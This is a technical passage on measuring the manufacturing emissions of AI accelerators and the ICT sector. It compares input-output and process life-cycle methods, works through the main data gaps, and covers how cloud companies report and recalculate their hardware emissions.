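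Part of the gap may also exist because the input-output tables leave out emissions from making machines and factories, which they record as investment instead of inputs. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which adding capital goods raised emissions by up to 60 per cent for office machinery. They conclude that this increase is too small to explain the whole gap.

Ecoinvent has fifteen entries that match American office machinery, but the American table's five sectors vary more in emissions per euro, so ecoinvent's larger number of products does not necessarily make it better for computers. Liu and colleagues recommend using manufacturers' data, where available, over ecoinvent's averages. This supports using footprints like Google's and NVIDIA's despite their gaps.

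High profit margins on accelerators distort the comparison in the opposite direction by making emissions per euro look very low. Without a reliable price, the size of a process result relative to a multiplier is therefore weak evidence of truncation.

### Three totals for the whole sector

Researchers who estimate the emissions of all information and communication technology (ICT) face the same choice of methods, and their totals differ almost threefold.

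Malmodin, Lövehagen and colleagues (2023) estimate in *ICT Sector Electricity Consumption and Greenhouse Gas Emissions* that ICT caused 1.4 per cent of global emissions in 2020. They combine product assessments and sales statistics with data from about 150 companies. Ericsson's summary of the study, *ICT used about 4% of the global electricity in the use stage* (2025), puts the total at 764 million tonnes, 36 per cent of it embodied. Data centres account for only 30 million tonnes of the embodied emissions, including 23 million for hardware.

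In *The real climate and transformative impact of ICT*, Freitag, Berners-Lee and colleagues (2021) reviewed estimates by three research groups, including an earlier one from Malmodin. They adjusted the estimates to cover the same equipment and put ICT's share of global greenhouse gas emissions at 1.8 to 2.8 per cent for 2020. Correcting for truncation raised the range to 2.1 to 3.9 per cent.

*The climate impact of ICT* (Freitag, Berners-Lee and colleagues, 2020), the longer version of the review, explains the correction. It uses an input-output model of 105 British industries to estimate that a typical process study leaves out about 40 per cent of embodied emissions and 18 per cent of emissions from use, mainly because such studies omit part of the supply chain behind electricity. An embodied figure of 300 million tonnes therefore becomes 500 million (300 ÷ 0.6). Freitag and colleagues call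 the results rough because British data do not represent the world economy.

Axenbeck, Kunkel and colleagues (2026), in *Between 2010 and 2021, global emissions from digital technologies were largely obscured*, use input-output analysis throughout. They estimate from the FIGARO tables that the digital industries, defined as hardware, communications and IT services, accounted for 2,141 million tonnes of emissions in 2021, or 4.1 per cent of the global total. Between 77 and 87 per cent of the emissions from producing these goods and services arise upstream, in Scope 3. Process studies also cover much of the upstream supply chain, so this share is not a truncation rate.

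The standard multiplier formula assigns emissions to the product that a final buyer receives, so the emissions from making a chip inside a car count towards the car. Axenbeck and colleagues extended the formula to find the digital share of such products' emissions. In the invented two-sector economy, delivering a euro of power and materials takes €0.09 of electronics, while delivering a euro of electronics takes €1.27. Multiplying the ratio of these amounts, 0.071, by the electronics multiplier of 0.335 kg gives 0.024 kg, the part of the 1.452 kg for power and materials that depends on electronics.

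With several digital industries, the calculation removes the first industry's contribution before working out the next one's, so that it doesn't count a server both as hardware and as part of the IT service that runs on it. In total, 42 per cent of the digital emissions were in non-digital products and services.

Charpentier and Blain (2024), in *Estimating the world ICT carbon footprint trajectory over the 2010-2019 decade*, call a total of this kind a production footprint. Production footprints of different industries overlap. For example, the emissions from making a chip used in a car count towards both the digital footprint and the car industry's, so adding up every industry's footprint would give more than the world's emissions.

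| | Malmodin and colleagues | Freitag and colleagues | Axenbeck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of global emissions | 1.4% (2020) | 2.1–3.9% (2020) | 4.1% (2021) |
| Million tonnes CO2e | 764 | 1,200–2,200 | 2,141 |
| Televisions | Counted separately | Included | Included |
| Electricity for devices at home | Included | Included | Left out |
| Electronics inside cars and machines | Communication modules only | Mostly left out | Included |
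| Main method | Company and product data | Process estimates with an input-output correction | Input-output analysis |

### The case for the lower estimate

Malmodin and his co-authors argue that measured data are more reliable than models. In *Electricity use and GHG emissions from the ICT sector*, Lövehagen (2026) writes that "Real data beat models and assumptions" and shows that old forecasts of data-centre electricity use and of computer and television sales were far too high. She estimates that the ICT sector emitted about 750 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2024, or 1.3 per cent of global emissions. According to Ericsson's *Electricity consumption continues to increase in the ICT sector*, data centres' electricity use grew by about 9 per cent a year after 2020, largely because of AI, but renewable power kept the sector's emissions from rising.

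Their second argument is about how they estimate embodied emissions. Ericsson (2025), summarising work on user devices, describes a supply-chain approach in which the researchers add up the emissions of electronics manufacturers, add an estimate for raw materials and divide the total among the industries that use electronics. A factory's reported emissions include those from its waste, failed chips and offices, all of which a product assessment can miss. The full 40 per cent correction would therefore probably be too large for such an estimate. Freitag and colleagues accept that Malmodin's truncation error is likely to be smaller than the average they assume.

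The Ericsson researchers also consider televisions and cars. They estimate 350 million tonnes for televisions and related media equipment but report this figure separately. A presentation published by ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, also has separate categories for electronics in vehicles, medical equipment, industry and the military.

The company data cover only about 35 per cent of upstream emissions, which weakens the results because the researchers had to estimate the rest. Freitag and colleagues also object that outsiders can't check some of the data, which companies supplied in confidence, and that the researchers work for the telecommunications companies Ericsson and Telia, but they do not claim that the results are wrong. Their own correction comes from a model by SWC, the consultancy where Freitag and Berners-Lee work, so neither side relies wholly on independent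 evidence.

### How much of the gap is truncation

Freitag and colleagues give enough figures to roughly break down the difference between Malmodin's earlier estimate for 2020 and the top of their own range.

| Step | Change (million tonnes) | New total | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malmodin's estimate for ICT | – | 690 | – |
| Add televisions and other consumer electronics | +397 | 1,087 | Definition |
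| Apply the correction to Malmodin's figures | +239 | 1,326 | Truncation |
| Use another group's highest estimate for ICT, also corrected | +920 | 2,246 | Mostly different data |

Differences in definition explain more of this gap than truncation does. The largest step comes from replacing Malmodin's data with Belkhir and Elmeligi's, which were extrapolated from data-centre figures for 2008. Belkhir and Elmeligi estimated 495 million tonnes for data centres in 2020, compared with Malmodin's 127 million, and Belkhir has since said that their estimate was too high. The 3.9 per cent at the top of the range is therefore poor evidence of how much process studies miss. The last step also includes a larger truncation correction, because the correction is a percentage applied to a larger figure.

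Truncation can't account for most of the difference from Axenbeck and colleagues either. If the published 764 million tonnes left out the full 40 per cent of embodied emissions and 18 per cent of emissions from use, the true total would be about 1,055 million tonnes, or 1.9 per cent of global emissions instead of 1.4 per cent. By this estimate, truncation explains at most about 0.5 of the 2.7 percentage points separating the published figure from their 4.1 per cent.

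The definition of the sector explains more. The 42 per cent of digital emissions in non-digital products equals about 900 million tonnes, or 1.7 percentage points. Malmodin and colleagues include some of this. For example, a bank's use of cloud computing falls within the 42 per cent, and they count the same data centres. Chips in cars show the difference in definition more clearly. Axenbeck and colleagues also include the IT services industry, while Lövehagen places ICT services outside the sector.

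However, Axenbeck and colleagues leave out the electricity that people use to run their devices at home, and they estimate that including it would raise their 2020 total by a little over 20 per cent. Matching the definitions would therefore mean adding some emissions to their total and subtracting others. Stefanie Kunkel, a co-author, acknowledges in a statement from her institute, RIFS, that what counts as a digital emission depends on how emissions are allocated in the statistics.

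The ICT sector is still hard to define with EXIOBASE because the product groups are too broad. *Counting own goals* (2026), which uses EXIOBASE to study trade between ICT and the oil and gas industry, has to include some media activities in its ICT sector.

Definition and truncation may not explain the whole gap between input-output and process estimates. Freitag and colleagues report an input-output analysis by Livia Cabernard of ETH Zurich that puts emissions from making ICT equipment in 2015 at about 1,100 million tonnes, including televisions, radios and the electronics inside other products. Removing the electronics inside other products, which account for 18 per cent, leaves about 900 million tonnes. That is about twice the average of 456 million that Freitag and colleagues calculate for 2020 after correcting for truncation. Either process studies leave out more than the correction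 assumes, or the input-output sectors overestimate the emissions of electronics.

None of these totals is enough to determine the footprint of an accelerator, because they cover a sector in which phones and computers cause far more embodied emissions than servers do, and the data for all three end before most of the growth in AI hardware.

### Checks to run on a result

Recalculating with a second input-output table is the easiest way to find a large error. The two tables should use the same year, currency and greenhouse gases, but take their product detail from different sources. Liu and colleagues found that national values outside South Korea were between 0.29 and 3.7 times EXIOBASE's, so a ratio outside that range needs an explanation. The analyst can then swap only the emissions data, as Liu and colleagues did, to see whether the problem is in the emissions data or the purchase data.

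The analyst can also recalculate the result using the same product group in a second country. Some differences between countries are real, such as China's higher emissions per euro. But the suspect figure for South Korean computers is more than three times the highest typical value for Chinese machinery and twelve times the highest for Japanese machinery, far more than differences in electricity or prices could plausibly explain.

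If a multiplier still looks odd, checking which sectors contribute most to it usually explains why. A sector's contribution is its direct emissions per euro multiplied by its entry in the product's column of the Leontief inverse. Axenbeck and colleagues find that electricity and gas supply accounts for 41 per cent of digital industries' emissions, basic metals for 11 per cent and mining for 10 per cent. A server multiplier that comes mostly from the computer assembler's own emissions is therefore probably wrong.

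The analyst should then trace the largest sources back through the supply chain, using the terms A, A² and so on, to see which purchases connect them to the product. If the largest path runs through glass for television screens, for example, the sector average is a poor match for an accelerator even when the total looks reasonable. If it runs through electricity for chip factories, the process inventory probably covers it already, and adding it would count it twice.

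Analysts can check the tables against producers' reported emissions. Suppose a chipmaker reports 10 million tonnes of Scope 1 and 2 emissions and €50 billion of revenue, or 0.2 kg per euro. The analyst should compare this with the table's direct emissions for the sector plus those from the electricity it buys, not with the full multiplier, which also includes the rest of the supply chain. The Scope 2 figure should use the local grid's average emissions, as the table does, rather than reflect the company's contracts for renewable power.

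It is better to check a table against several producers than one, because profit margins and gas treatment vary between companies. The factories' own figures are also better for this than the Scope 3 figures of the brands that buy from them. Ericsson tried both for user devices and got different totals. A brand's Scope 3 figure may also be a spend-based estimate from the table the analyst is checking.

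## The missing data that matter most

Comparing tables can expose a wrong entry, but it can't supply data missing from all of them. NVIDIA's B200 is a useful reference for judging the size of these gaps. Its process footprint is 284 kg CO2e per GPU, and the earlier price example added an illustrative 60 kg from input-output data, for a total of 344 kg.

### Sector detail

EXIOBASE puts the chips in an accelerator in the same product group as televisions and phones, so it has no separate record of what accelerator makers buy. If accelerators differed from their group as much as the most extreme American machinery sectors differ from theirs, the 60 kg addition could be anywhere from 17 to 222 kg, and the B200's total would be between 301 and 506 kg. That range is probably too wide because it comes from machinery of every kind, including vehicles, but nobody has measured a narrower one for accelerators.

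Input-output tables are much more reliable for national totals than for single products. Liu and colleagues cite uncertainties of 2 to 16 per cent for the carbon footprint of a whole country's consumption, compared with 50 to 130 per cent for types of machinery. Errors in individual products partly cancel out in a national total, so a reliable total is little evidence that the estimate for an accelerator is reliable.

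More detailed national tables fill part of the gap. *How materials, energy, transport, and capital contribute to emissions*, by Hertwich, Liu and Jiang, uses American tables with 65 types of machinery, compared with five in earlier studies that used EXIOBASE. South Korea, which makes much of the world's high-bandwidth memory, has a detailed model called KREEIO, built to study electronics. However, Liu and colleagues found that KREEIO reports emissions only as a single CO2e total, which was calculated with warming factors from 1990 and doesn't list the gases included. An analyst therefore can't update the factors or add a missing gas with confidence.

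In *Decoding Environmental Impacts of Machinery and Equipment in Europe*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues are working on a more lasting solution by putting national production recipes for machinery into EXIOBASE. This would keep the trade links between countries and separate the products better, but it still wouldn't separate an accelerator from a cheap microcontroller. Separating those would require a breakdown of what TSMC, NVIDIA and the memory makers buy for their AI products.

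### The age of the tables

EXIOBASE's emissions data end in 2022, and many of its detailed figures for what each industry uses in production date back to 2007. High-bandwidth memory made up roughly 5 per cent of the market for DRAM, the working memory of computers, in 2024 and 10 per cent in 2025, according to *Direct Emissions in Semiconductor Manufacturing Are Increasing Again* (2026), a brief from the European think tank Interface. Even a perfect table for 2022 would describe an industry that made very little high-bandwidth memory.

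Old data bias the result in two directions. They overstate the emissions from making a gigabyte of memory, because factories become more efficient. SK hynix cut its Scope 1 and 2 emissions per gigabyte by a third between 2021 and 2024, according to The Star's *Meeting surging demand for AI memory chips has a climate cost* (2026), so its 2021 figure would be 50 per cent too high for memory made in 2024. Old data also understate how much memory an accelerator holds, because the amount grows each year. NVIDIA's GB300 has 288 gigabytes per GPU, against 192 for its predecessor, the GB200. At the B200 board's 0.78 kg per gigabyte, the extra memory adds 75 kg of emissions per GPU.

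In a hybrid assessment, a current process inventory captures the larger memory, so the age of the input-output table affects only the amount added from it. If the 60 kg added were 50 per cent too high, the correct figure would be 40 kg, and the B200's total would fall by 20 kg. In a purely spend-based estimate, the table's age affects the whole total. Chipmakers' annual reports could help analysts adjust an old multiplier, but only if the companies also published how many wafers they made.

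### Capital goods

Standard tables record machines and factories as investment, outside the matrix A, so the multiplier for a chip includes emissions from generating the electricity that ran an etching machine but not from making the machine. This omission always biases the multiplier downwards.

To add capital goods back, researchers estimate how much equipment and how many buildings each sector wears out per euro of output. They put these amounts in a second table, K, and calculate:

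M = s(I − A − K)⁻¹

Suppose that, in the invented two-sector economy, making one euro of electronics also wears out 10 cents' worth of capital goods, 5 cents from each sector. The electronics multiplier then rises by 36 per cent, from 0.335 to 0.456 kg per euro.

Södersten, Wood and Hertwich did this for EXIOBASE in *Endogenizing Capital in MRIO Models* (2018). Liu and colleagues report that it raised national consumption footprints by 7 to 48 per cent, while the 2018 paper's abstract gives increases of up to 57 per cent for some countries. A version of K is available in the public dataset *Capital use matrices*, but it matches EXIOBASE 3.8.2. Users of version 3.10.1 have to either assume that each industry's use of equipment has barely changed or build a new table.

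These percentages describe whole countries' consumption, including food and housing. For machinery, Liu and colleagues cite increases of up to 25 per cent in OECD countries and 30 to 60 per cent elsewhere. Chip factories need unusually expensive equipment, so their increase could be at the high end or beyond it. In Krishnan and colleagues' 2008 study of a wafer, equipment added 22 per cent to the energy used for everything else.

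#### Why the year matters

An analyst can assign to an industry's output the emissions from making either the equipment it bought that year or the equipment it wore out. In a stable industry the two amounts are about the same. Chen, Ohshita and colleagues (2018) point out in *Consumption-based greenhouse gas emissions accounting with capital stock change* that conventional accounts implicitly treat the emissions from making new capital as equal to those embodied in worn-out capital.

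The assumption fails for a fast-growing industry. The table below is based on machines that last ten years and lose a tenth of their value each year, starting in the year of purchase.

| Yearly growth in purchases | Purchases this year | Wear this year | Purchases ÷ wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 100 | 68 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 100 | 40 | 2.5 |

At 30 per cent growth, attributing all of this year's equipment purchases to this year's chips would overstate the equipment's share by a factor of 2.5, because most of those machines will make chips for other buyers in later years.

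The year of purchase also determines which table to use, because a machine built in 2019 caused emissions at 2019's factories and power stations. Ye, Hertwich and colleagues (2021), in *Linking the Environmental Pressures of China’s Capital Development to Global Final Consumption*, tracked this with EXIOBASE data for 1995 to 2015:

1. They spread each year's investment over the following years, with a constant percentage of the remaining value wearing out each year. At 20 per cent, a €100 million machine would lose €20 million in the first year, €16 million in the second and €12.8 million in the third.
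2. They calculated the emissions from making the worn-out part with the table for the year of purchase.
3. They assigned those emissions to whatever people consumed in the year of wear.

Only 35 per cent of the capital that China acquired over those two decades had worn out by 2015. Ye and colleagues calculate that ignoring the links between capital and later consumption would misstate China's footprints by −61 to +114 per cent, depending on the type of impact. Chip factories have grown in a similar burst, so timing errors are likely there too.

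For a single accelerator, it is simpler to divide the cost of the equipment by all the wafers it will process, as Krishnan and colleagues do. In an invented example, a factory with €15 billion of machines that makes 50,000 wafers a month for ten years would use €2,500 of equipment per wafer, or 750 kg at 0.3 kg per euro. Epoch AI's cost estimates imply about 38 working B200 dies per wafer, so the two dies in a B200 would account for about 40 kg. The equipment that makes the memory would add to this. Chipmakers already have the equipment spending and wafer output for each factory, which would replace most of this guesswork.

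### Fluorinated gases

Seven fluorinated gases account for 80 to 90 per cent of a chip factory's direct emissions, according to Interface. Four are perfluorocarbons (CF4, C2F6, C3F8 and C4F8), and the others are trifluoromethane (CHF3), nitrogen trifluoride (NF3) and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6). Factories use them to etch patterns into wafers and to clean the machines. Some of them warm the climate about 25,000 times as much as the same weight of CO2, according to the trade site SemiWiki.

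EXIOBASE has an entry for sulphur hexafluoride and combined entries for perfluorocarbons and for hydrofluorocarbons, which include trifluoromethane. Nitrogen trifluoride belongs to none of these, so analysts should check whether their release lists it. Omitting it lowers the multiplier. Even with every gas included, the multiplier would still be too low for chips, because the table averages chip factories with television and phone assembly, which uses hardly any of these gases.

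Abatement equipment, which burns the gases or breaks them down in a plasma, changes the figure far more than most process details. It must be near the machines because the water scrubbers that treat a whole factory's exhaust remove none of the greenhouse gases. In the wafer study by Krishnan and colleagues, deposition, which lays thin films on the wafer and requires frequent cleaning, was the largest source after abatement. Etching was second, mainly because it released nitrous oxide, which the equipment destroys less effectively. Nitrous oxide is not a fluorinated gas, so an inventory limited to the seven gases would miss it.

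In that study, abatement removed 176 of the 224 kg CO2e per wafer. Without abatement, manufacturing a B200's two processor dies would emit about 9 kg CO2e more, assuming 38 working dies per wafer. This is a low estimate for a current accelerator because it leaves out the memory, and stacked memory needs especially frequent etching and cleaning. An expert at the research institute IIASA told The Star that abatement systems usually cost hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars per production line, so analysts shouldn't assume that every line has one.

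Company reports show the industry's total emissions but not the gases per wafer. Interface added up direct emissions from 29 chipmakers and found that they rose from 15.4 million tonnes in 2015 to 27.3 million in 2021, fell to 19.2 million in 2023, and rose 7 per cent in 2024. It suggests that demand for AI memory is one cause of the 2024 increase. The evidence is thin because high-bandwidth memory was still a small part of the market. Samsung also first reported its nitrogen trifluoride emissions in 2024, so part of the increase may be due to a change in reporting. Analysts need to know how much of each gas a factory uses per wafer and what share it destroys.

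### Memory, packaging and chemicals

*Expert Assessment* says that no manufacturer has published a life cycle assessment of making its own GPUs. NVIDIA's product footprints come closest, but they are summaries and depend on imec's model, as do the results from Google and Watson's team.

SK hynix's emissions per gigabyte are averaged across different kinds of memory, so they are not a reliable independent check on estimates for high-bandwidth memory. Interface reports Micron's statement that making one bit of high-bandwidth memory means making three fewer bits of conventional memory. An average dominated by conventional memory could therefore understate the factory emissions from a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory by a factor of up to three.

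Packaging yields are just as hard to find. The 99 per cent survival rate that Watson and colleagues use for each attachment is an assumption, as is their fixed yield for the memory dies themselves. A failure at any of 25 attachments can destroy a memory die, so small changes in the rate have a large effect:

| Dies that survive each attachment | Extra emissions per memory die in a working GPU |
|---|---|
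| 99.5% | 13% |
| 99% | 29% |
| 98% | 66% |

NVIDIA's footprint for the B200 includes about 140 kg for memory. If that figure is based on 99 per cent survival and the real rate is 98 per cent, the memory's footprint is about 181 kg. Failed packages also waste processor dies, so the full effect would be larger. NVIDIA, TSMC and the memory makers know the real rates but treat them as trade secrets.

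Memory is likely to become more important. *The AI Carbon Challenge* (2025) summarises a forecast sold by TechInsights, a chip analysis firm. It projects that the average accelerator will contain about 250 memory dies by 2030, six times as many as in what it calls current generations. It also projects that the average accelerator's footprint will exceed one tonne by 2029. Readers can't check the yields behind these figures without buying the forecast.

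Chemicals are a smaller problem, although the data are just as scarce. Krishnan and colleagues had process data only for industrial grades of some chemicals and left out the energy needed to purify them further. Their example of hydrogen peroxide suggests that the omission matters little. Making the industrial grade takes 6.7 MJ per kilogram, and two further rounds of purification add 1.5 MJ, or 22 per cent. Adding 22 per cent to all the chemicals with process data would raise the wafer's total energy by less than 1 per cent.

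Their full estimate for chemicals was 1,510 MJ per wafer, against 1,020 MJ in an earlier estimate by Williams. The difference is 3.5 per cent of the energy used to make the wafer. Newer chips need more steps and more chemicals, so chemicals' share of the energy may have grown, but they would have to be badly underestimated to matter as much as memory. A few measured inventories for the most heavily used speciality chemicals would help more than another sector average.

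### Electricity

Most AI chips are made in East Asia, especially Taiwan and South Korea, and Greenpeace (2025) argues that the climate impact of making them has received much less attention than the electricity use of data centres. EXIOBASE assigns a factory its country's electricity mix, but a chipmaker's own accounts may use a very different figure because they reflect contracts for renewable power.

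The second column below shows these contract-based (market-based) emissions per kilowatt-hour, derived from company reports for 2024. The third shows the resulting emissions for the hypothetical die used earlier, which takes 2.5 kWh of electricity per square centimetre and causes another 0.75 kg of emissions from gases and materials.

| Company | Electricity (g CO2e per kWh) | Example die (kg CO2e per cm²) |
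|---|---|---|
| Micron | 435 | 1.84 |
| TSMC | 428 | 1.82 |
| Samsung's chip division | 347 | 1.62 |
| SK hynix | 138 | 1.09 |
| Intel | 10 | 0.78 |

SK hynix's figure is 40 per cent of Samsung's, although both companies are South Korean. The difference reflects what the companies bought more than the electricity that physically reached their factories. A company can also match its annual consumption with solar power while its factories run at night on whatever the grid supplies.

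The grid average in an input-output table already includes the wind and solar farms that chipmakers claim through contracts. An analyst who uses SK hynix's contracts for its factory and the Korean average for all its suppliers therefore counts the same clean electricity twice. It is more consistent to use the local grid average throughout and report the contract-based result separately.

A factory's location can affect a chip's manufacturing emissions more than the complexity of the process. SemiWiki describes a TechInsights comparison of two advanced manufacturing processes, Intel's 18A in the United States and TSMC's N2 in Taiwan. Although Intel's process includes extra steps to deliver power through the back of the chip, it had lower emissions per die because the American grid is cleaner.

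Estimates of the amount of electricity can also be wrong. Production machines use only about 56 per cent of a chip factory's electricity, according to Interface's *Semiconductor Emission Explorer*. Chillers, abatement systems and other utilities use the rest, so an inventory of the production steps alone would miss nearly half. A table that starts from spending can underestimate electricity use because large factories often pay less per kilowatt-hour than small ones. If a chipmaker paid €0.10 and the sector average was €0.15, each euro would buy 50 per cent more electricity than the average implies.

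This gap is easier to close than the others because it involves few companies. Samsung, TSMC, Micron, Intel and SK hynix account for nearly 69 per cent of the energy use that chipmakers report. If these five companies published electricity use per wafer for each factory, analysts could apply local grid data.

### Supplier reports as a third source

Chipmakers' annual emissions come from neither a product inventory nor an input-output table, so they could serve as an independent check. The difficulty is working out how much of a company's total belongs to AI hardware. A preprint from 2026 attempts this for 2024. It divides an AI server into twelve parts, such as processors, high-bandwidth memory and cooling, and assigns emissions with a formula that amounts to:

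company's Scope 1 and 2 emissions × part's share of the server × company's share of supplying that part × adjustment for incomplete evidence

Estimated emissions from high-bandwidth memory are 2.0 million tonnes CO2e based on local grid electricity and 1.5 million based on the companies' electricity contracts. The researchers found too little public evidence on most network, power and cooling equipment, so they left its emissions unallocated rather than counting them as zero.

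A rough check suggests that 2.0 million tonnes is too high. Interface quotes Micron's estimate that the market for high-bandwidth memory was worth $16 billion in 2024. At Epoch AI's price of about $15 per gigabyte, that would buy 1.07 billion gigabytes. NVIDIA's H100 footprint gives 0.85 kg per gigabyte, or 0.9 million tonnes in total, less than half of the preprint's figure. The preprint's figure should be lower than the one based on NVIDIA's footprint, because it excludes the memory makers' suppliers and NVIDIA's includes them. For the two to be consistent, the average price in 2024 would have to have been below about $7 per gigabyte. TechInsights estimates that manufacturing all AI GPUs that year, including their memory, emitted 1.8 million tonnes.

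The formula is a likely reason for the difference. It uses a part's share of a server's footprint, which does not show how much of the manufacturer's production goes into AI servers. Suppose memory accounts for 20 per cent of a server's footprint and one company makes half of the world's high-bandwidth memory. The formula assigns 10 per cent of that company's emissions to AI, whether AI memory is 5 per cent of its production or 50 per cent. If the company opened a factory for phone memory, the formula would assign more emissions to AI.

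A better allocation would start from the company's output, but the result depends heavily on whether output is measured in bits or wafers. SK hynix had 35 per cent of the DRAM market and 51 per cent of the market for high-bandwidth memory in 2024. If all of Interface's market shares refer to bits, high-bandwidth memory was about 7 per cent of the company's DRAM. It would have used about 19 per cent of the DRAM wafers, because each bit displaces three conventional ones. The company's direct emissions were 3.7 million tonnes. If all of them are counted as DRAM emissions, the AI share would be 0.27 million tonnes by bits or 0.71 million by wafers. Wafers are the better basis because gas and electricity use depend on the number of wafers processed. Allocating by revenue would reintroduce the price problem.

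Reported Scope 1 and 2 emissions also omit those from producing silicon, chemicals and equipment, which accounted for about half of the energy use in the 2008 wafer study. Supplier reports are therefore most useful for setting an upper limit: estimated factory emissions from AI memory should not exceed the memory makers' total emissions. For the reports to provide more than this limit, companies would have to report emissions and wafer output separately for each product line.

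### Which gaps to close first

The order below reflects a judgement about which gaps matter most in a hybrid assessment of one accelerator that uses a current process inventory. The gap sizes are calculated for the B200 from a mix of published and invented figures, so they show only the rough scale of each gap.

| Rank | Gap | Illustrative change (kg CO2e) | What the calculation assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
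| 1 | Memory and packaging | +41 | 98% of dies survive each attachment instead of 99%; memory only |
| 2 | Capital goods | +40 | Invented factory costs; processor dies only |
| 3 | Sector detail | −43 to +162 | The addition varies as much as American machinery does |
| 4 | Factory electricity | −35 | Contracts cut memory emissions by a quarter, as in the preprint |
| 5 | Fluorinated gases | +9 | No abatement, with 2008 data; processor dies only |
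| 6 | Age of the tables | −20 | The addition is 50% too high |
| 7 | Speciality chemicals | ±10 | The two wafer estimates differ by 3.5% of the total |

Memory and packaging come first because they account for about half of the footprint and because every detailed estimate depends on one model. The 41 kg covers only one assumption about yield, and an error in the memory process itself could be larger. Capital goods come second because omitting them always lowers the result and because the memory factories' equipment would add to the 40 kg.

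Sector detail has the widest range, but it ranks third because the extremes come from products that have little in common with chips. An analyst can also limit the addition by checking it against the accelerator's price and known margins. For a plain spend-based estimate, sector detail would rank first and the age of the table would move up, because the whole result depends on the multiplier.

Fluorinated gases rank above the age of the tables, even though their figure is smaller, because the 9 kg figure leaves out memory and comes from a much simpler chip. This is the least certain placement in the ranking. One set of measurements from TSMC and the main memory makers, covering electricity, gases, equipment and yield per wafer, would largely close four of the seven gaps: memory and packaging, capital goods, electricity and fluorinated gases.

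## Which uses the results can support

Cloud companies publish their emissions every year, whether or not chipmakers provide better data. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have each built a method for estimating the emissions from making their data-centre hardware, and all three try to avoid spend-based estimates.

### How the largest buyers estimate emissions

AWS starts from the bill of materials for each server rack and uses one of four routes for each part, depending on the data available. From best to worst, they are:

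1. **Engineering data.** For a chip, AWS enters the die size and manufacturing technology into imec's factory model.
2. **A model for that type of part.** The model for solid-state drives uses storage capacity, supplier and technology generation.
3. **A category average.** For small parts such as cable connectors, a language model picks an emission factor that matches the part's description.
4. **Spending.** AWS multiplies the cost by a USEEIO factor for the sector.

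Each route has a quality score. When AWS has one figure for an assembly and separate figures for its parts, its software keeps whichever scores higher. For example, a higher-scoring footprint for a complete power supply would replace spend-based estimates for the coils and screws inside it. Using only one also prevents AWS from counting the parts twice.

AWS says spend-based estimates show roughly where emissions are high but can mislead in sectors whose products and business models vary widely. However, when a rack's parts list is missing or relies too heavily on spending data, AWS still uses cost, along with features such as weight and number of servers, to predict the rack's emissions.

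Microsoft has process data for over 97 per cent of its cloud server racks, according to Frost, Sousa and Aspauza in *How Microsoft is advancing embodied carbon measurement at scale for Azure hardware* (January 2026). Matching the materials in one server to a process database by hand can take more than 100 hours, so Microsoft automated most of that work. When a part lacks complete data, software suggests similar parts and an analyst chooses one.

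Frost and colleagues moved away from spend-based estimates because sector averages don't keep up with new hardware and don't reflect changes in how a supplier makes a part. For example, if a memory maker switched to clean electricity and raised its price by 5 per cent, a spend-based estimate of its emissions would rise by 5 per cent. Microsoft therefore can't use such estimates to find out which suppliers to work with or how much each change would reduce emissions.

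Meta combines suppliers' product footprints, its own models and cost-based estimates. A product footprint typically takes months to produce, so Meta uses software to find parts with similar descriptions and applies the same footprint to them once staff have checked the match. It tries to avoid cost-based estimates because they tie emissions too closely to what it pays, and because supply chain disruptions can make them less accurate.

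These are sound reasons for using process data for chips and other physical parts, but weaker reasons for leaving out services and factory equipment, which process inventories often miss. AWS and Meta use spending to estimate parts they know about but can't model. None of the three companies describes using input-output data to look for inputs missing from the parts list.

Microsoft's coverage figure of 97 per cent describes the type of data it uses, not how much of the supply chain the data include. The figure would be the same even if its process results missed a fifth of the true emissions. Microsoft and AWS both use imec's model for chips, so their results are not independent.

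Frost and colleagues recognise the boundary problem and call on the industry to quantify the differences between process assessment, input-output assessment and corporate footprints. The cloud companies are well placed to do this because they know what is in a rack and what they paid for it. Comparing a process total with a spend-based total would largely measure suppliers' profit margins. A better test would keep the process result for one rack and add estimates for the services and equipment that result leaves out.

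### When the method changes and the emissions don't

Switching from spending data to process data can make a company's reported emissions fall even as its real emissions rise. In the invented example below, a company buys the same model of server in both years. The spend-based estimate is 10 tonnes CO2e per server, and the process-based estimate is 4 tonnes.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
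| Servers bought | 1,000 | 1,500 | +50% |
| Published total, with a switch to process data in 2026 (tonnes) | 10,000 | 6,000 | −40% |
| Process data in both years (tonnes) | 4,000 | 6,000 | +50% |
| Spending data in both years (tonnes) | 10,000 | 15,000 | +50% |

The published figures show a 40 per cent cut, although the company's emissions rose by 50 per cent. If the company had promised to halve its 2025 emissions by 2030, its target would be 5,000 tonnes and it would appear to have made most of the promised cut. Recalculating 2025 with process data lowers the target to 2,000 tonnes and shows that the company is moving away from it.

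In Smith and colleagues' comparison of methods for data-centre equipment, switching from the spend-based result to the life cycle result would cut the reported figure by about a third.

The existing Scope 3 standard already includes guidance on recalculating a base year after a significant improvement in data quality. A company that switches should publish:

- earlier years recalculated with the new method, including the base year for any target
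- at least one year calculated with both methods
- the change in tonnes due to the method, separate from the change due to purchases
- any inputs that the old method included and the new one leaves out

The last item matters because the lower figure may partly correct an overestimate and partly leave out real emissions. If each server in the example really caused 5 tonnes, the switch removed 5 tonnes of overestimate and 1 tonne of real emissions per server.

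A company that lacks the parts lists to recalculate older years can estimate a conversion factor from the year calculated with both methods. In 2026 the spend-based total is 2.5 times the process total, so dividing the 2025 spend-based total by 2.5 gives 4,000 tonnes. This works because the servers and prices stayed the same. It would be unreliable for a company that had moved from ordinary servers to accelerators, because accelerators have much higher profit margins.

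### The GHG Protocol's Scope 3 revision

The 2011 Scope 3 standard still applies in late 2026. It covers the cradle-to-gate emissions of servers and buildings, and companies may use spend-based data if they describe their data and methods. GHG Protocol is now merging its corporate standards with the one from ISO, the international standards body. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026) schedules a public consultation for the second quarter of 2027 and publication for the fourth quarter of 2028. The Corporate Standard working group has postponed its work on tracking emissions over time to its second phase, so the rules on recalculating past years could still change.

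The revision will also affect mandatory reports, because IFRS S2, an international standard for climate disclosures, requires companies to measure emissions under the GHG Protocol's Corporate Standard. More than 40 jurisdictions, including Japan and South Korea, have adopted IFRS S2 or plan to, so chip suppliers there may also have to publish more data.

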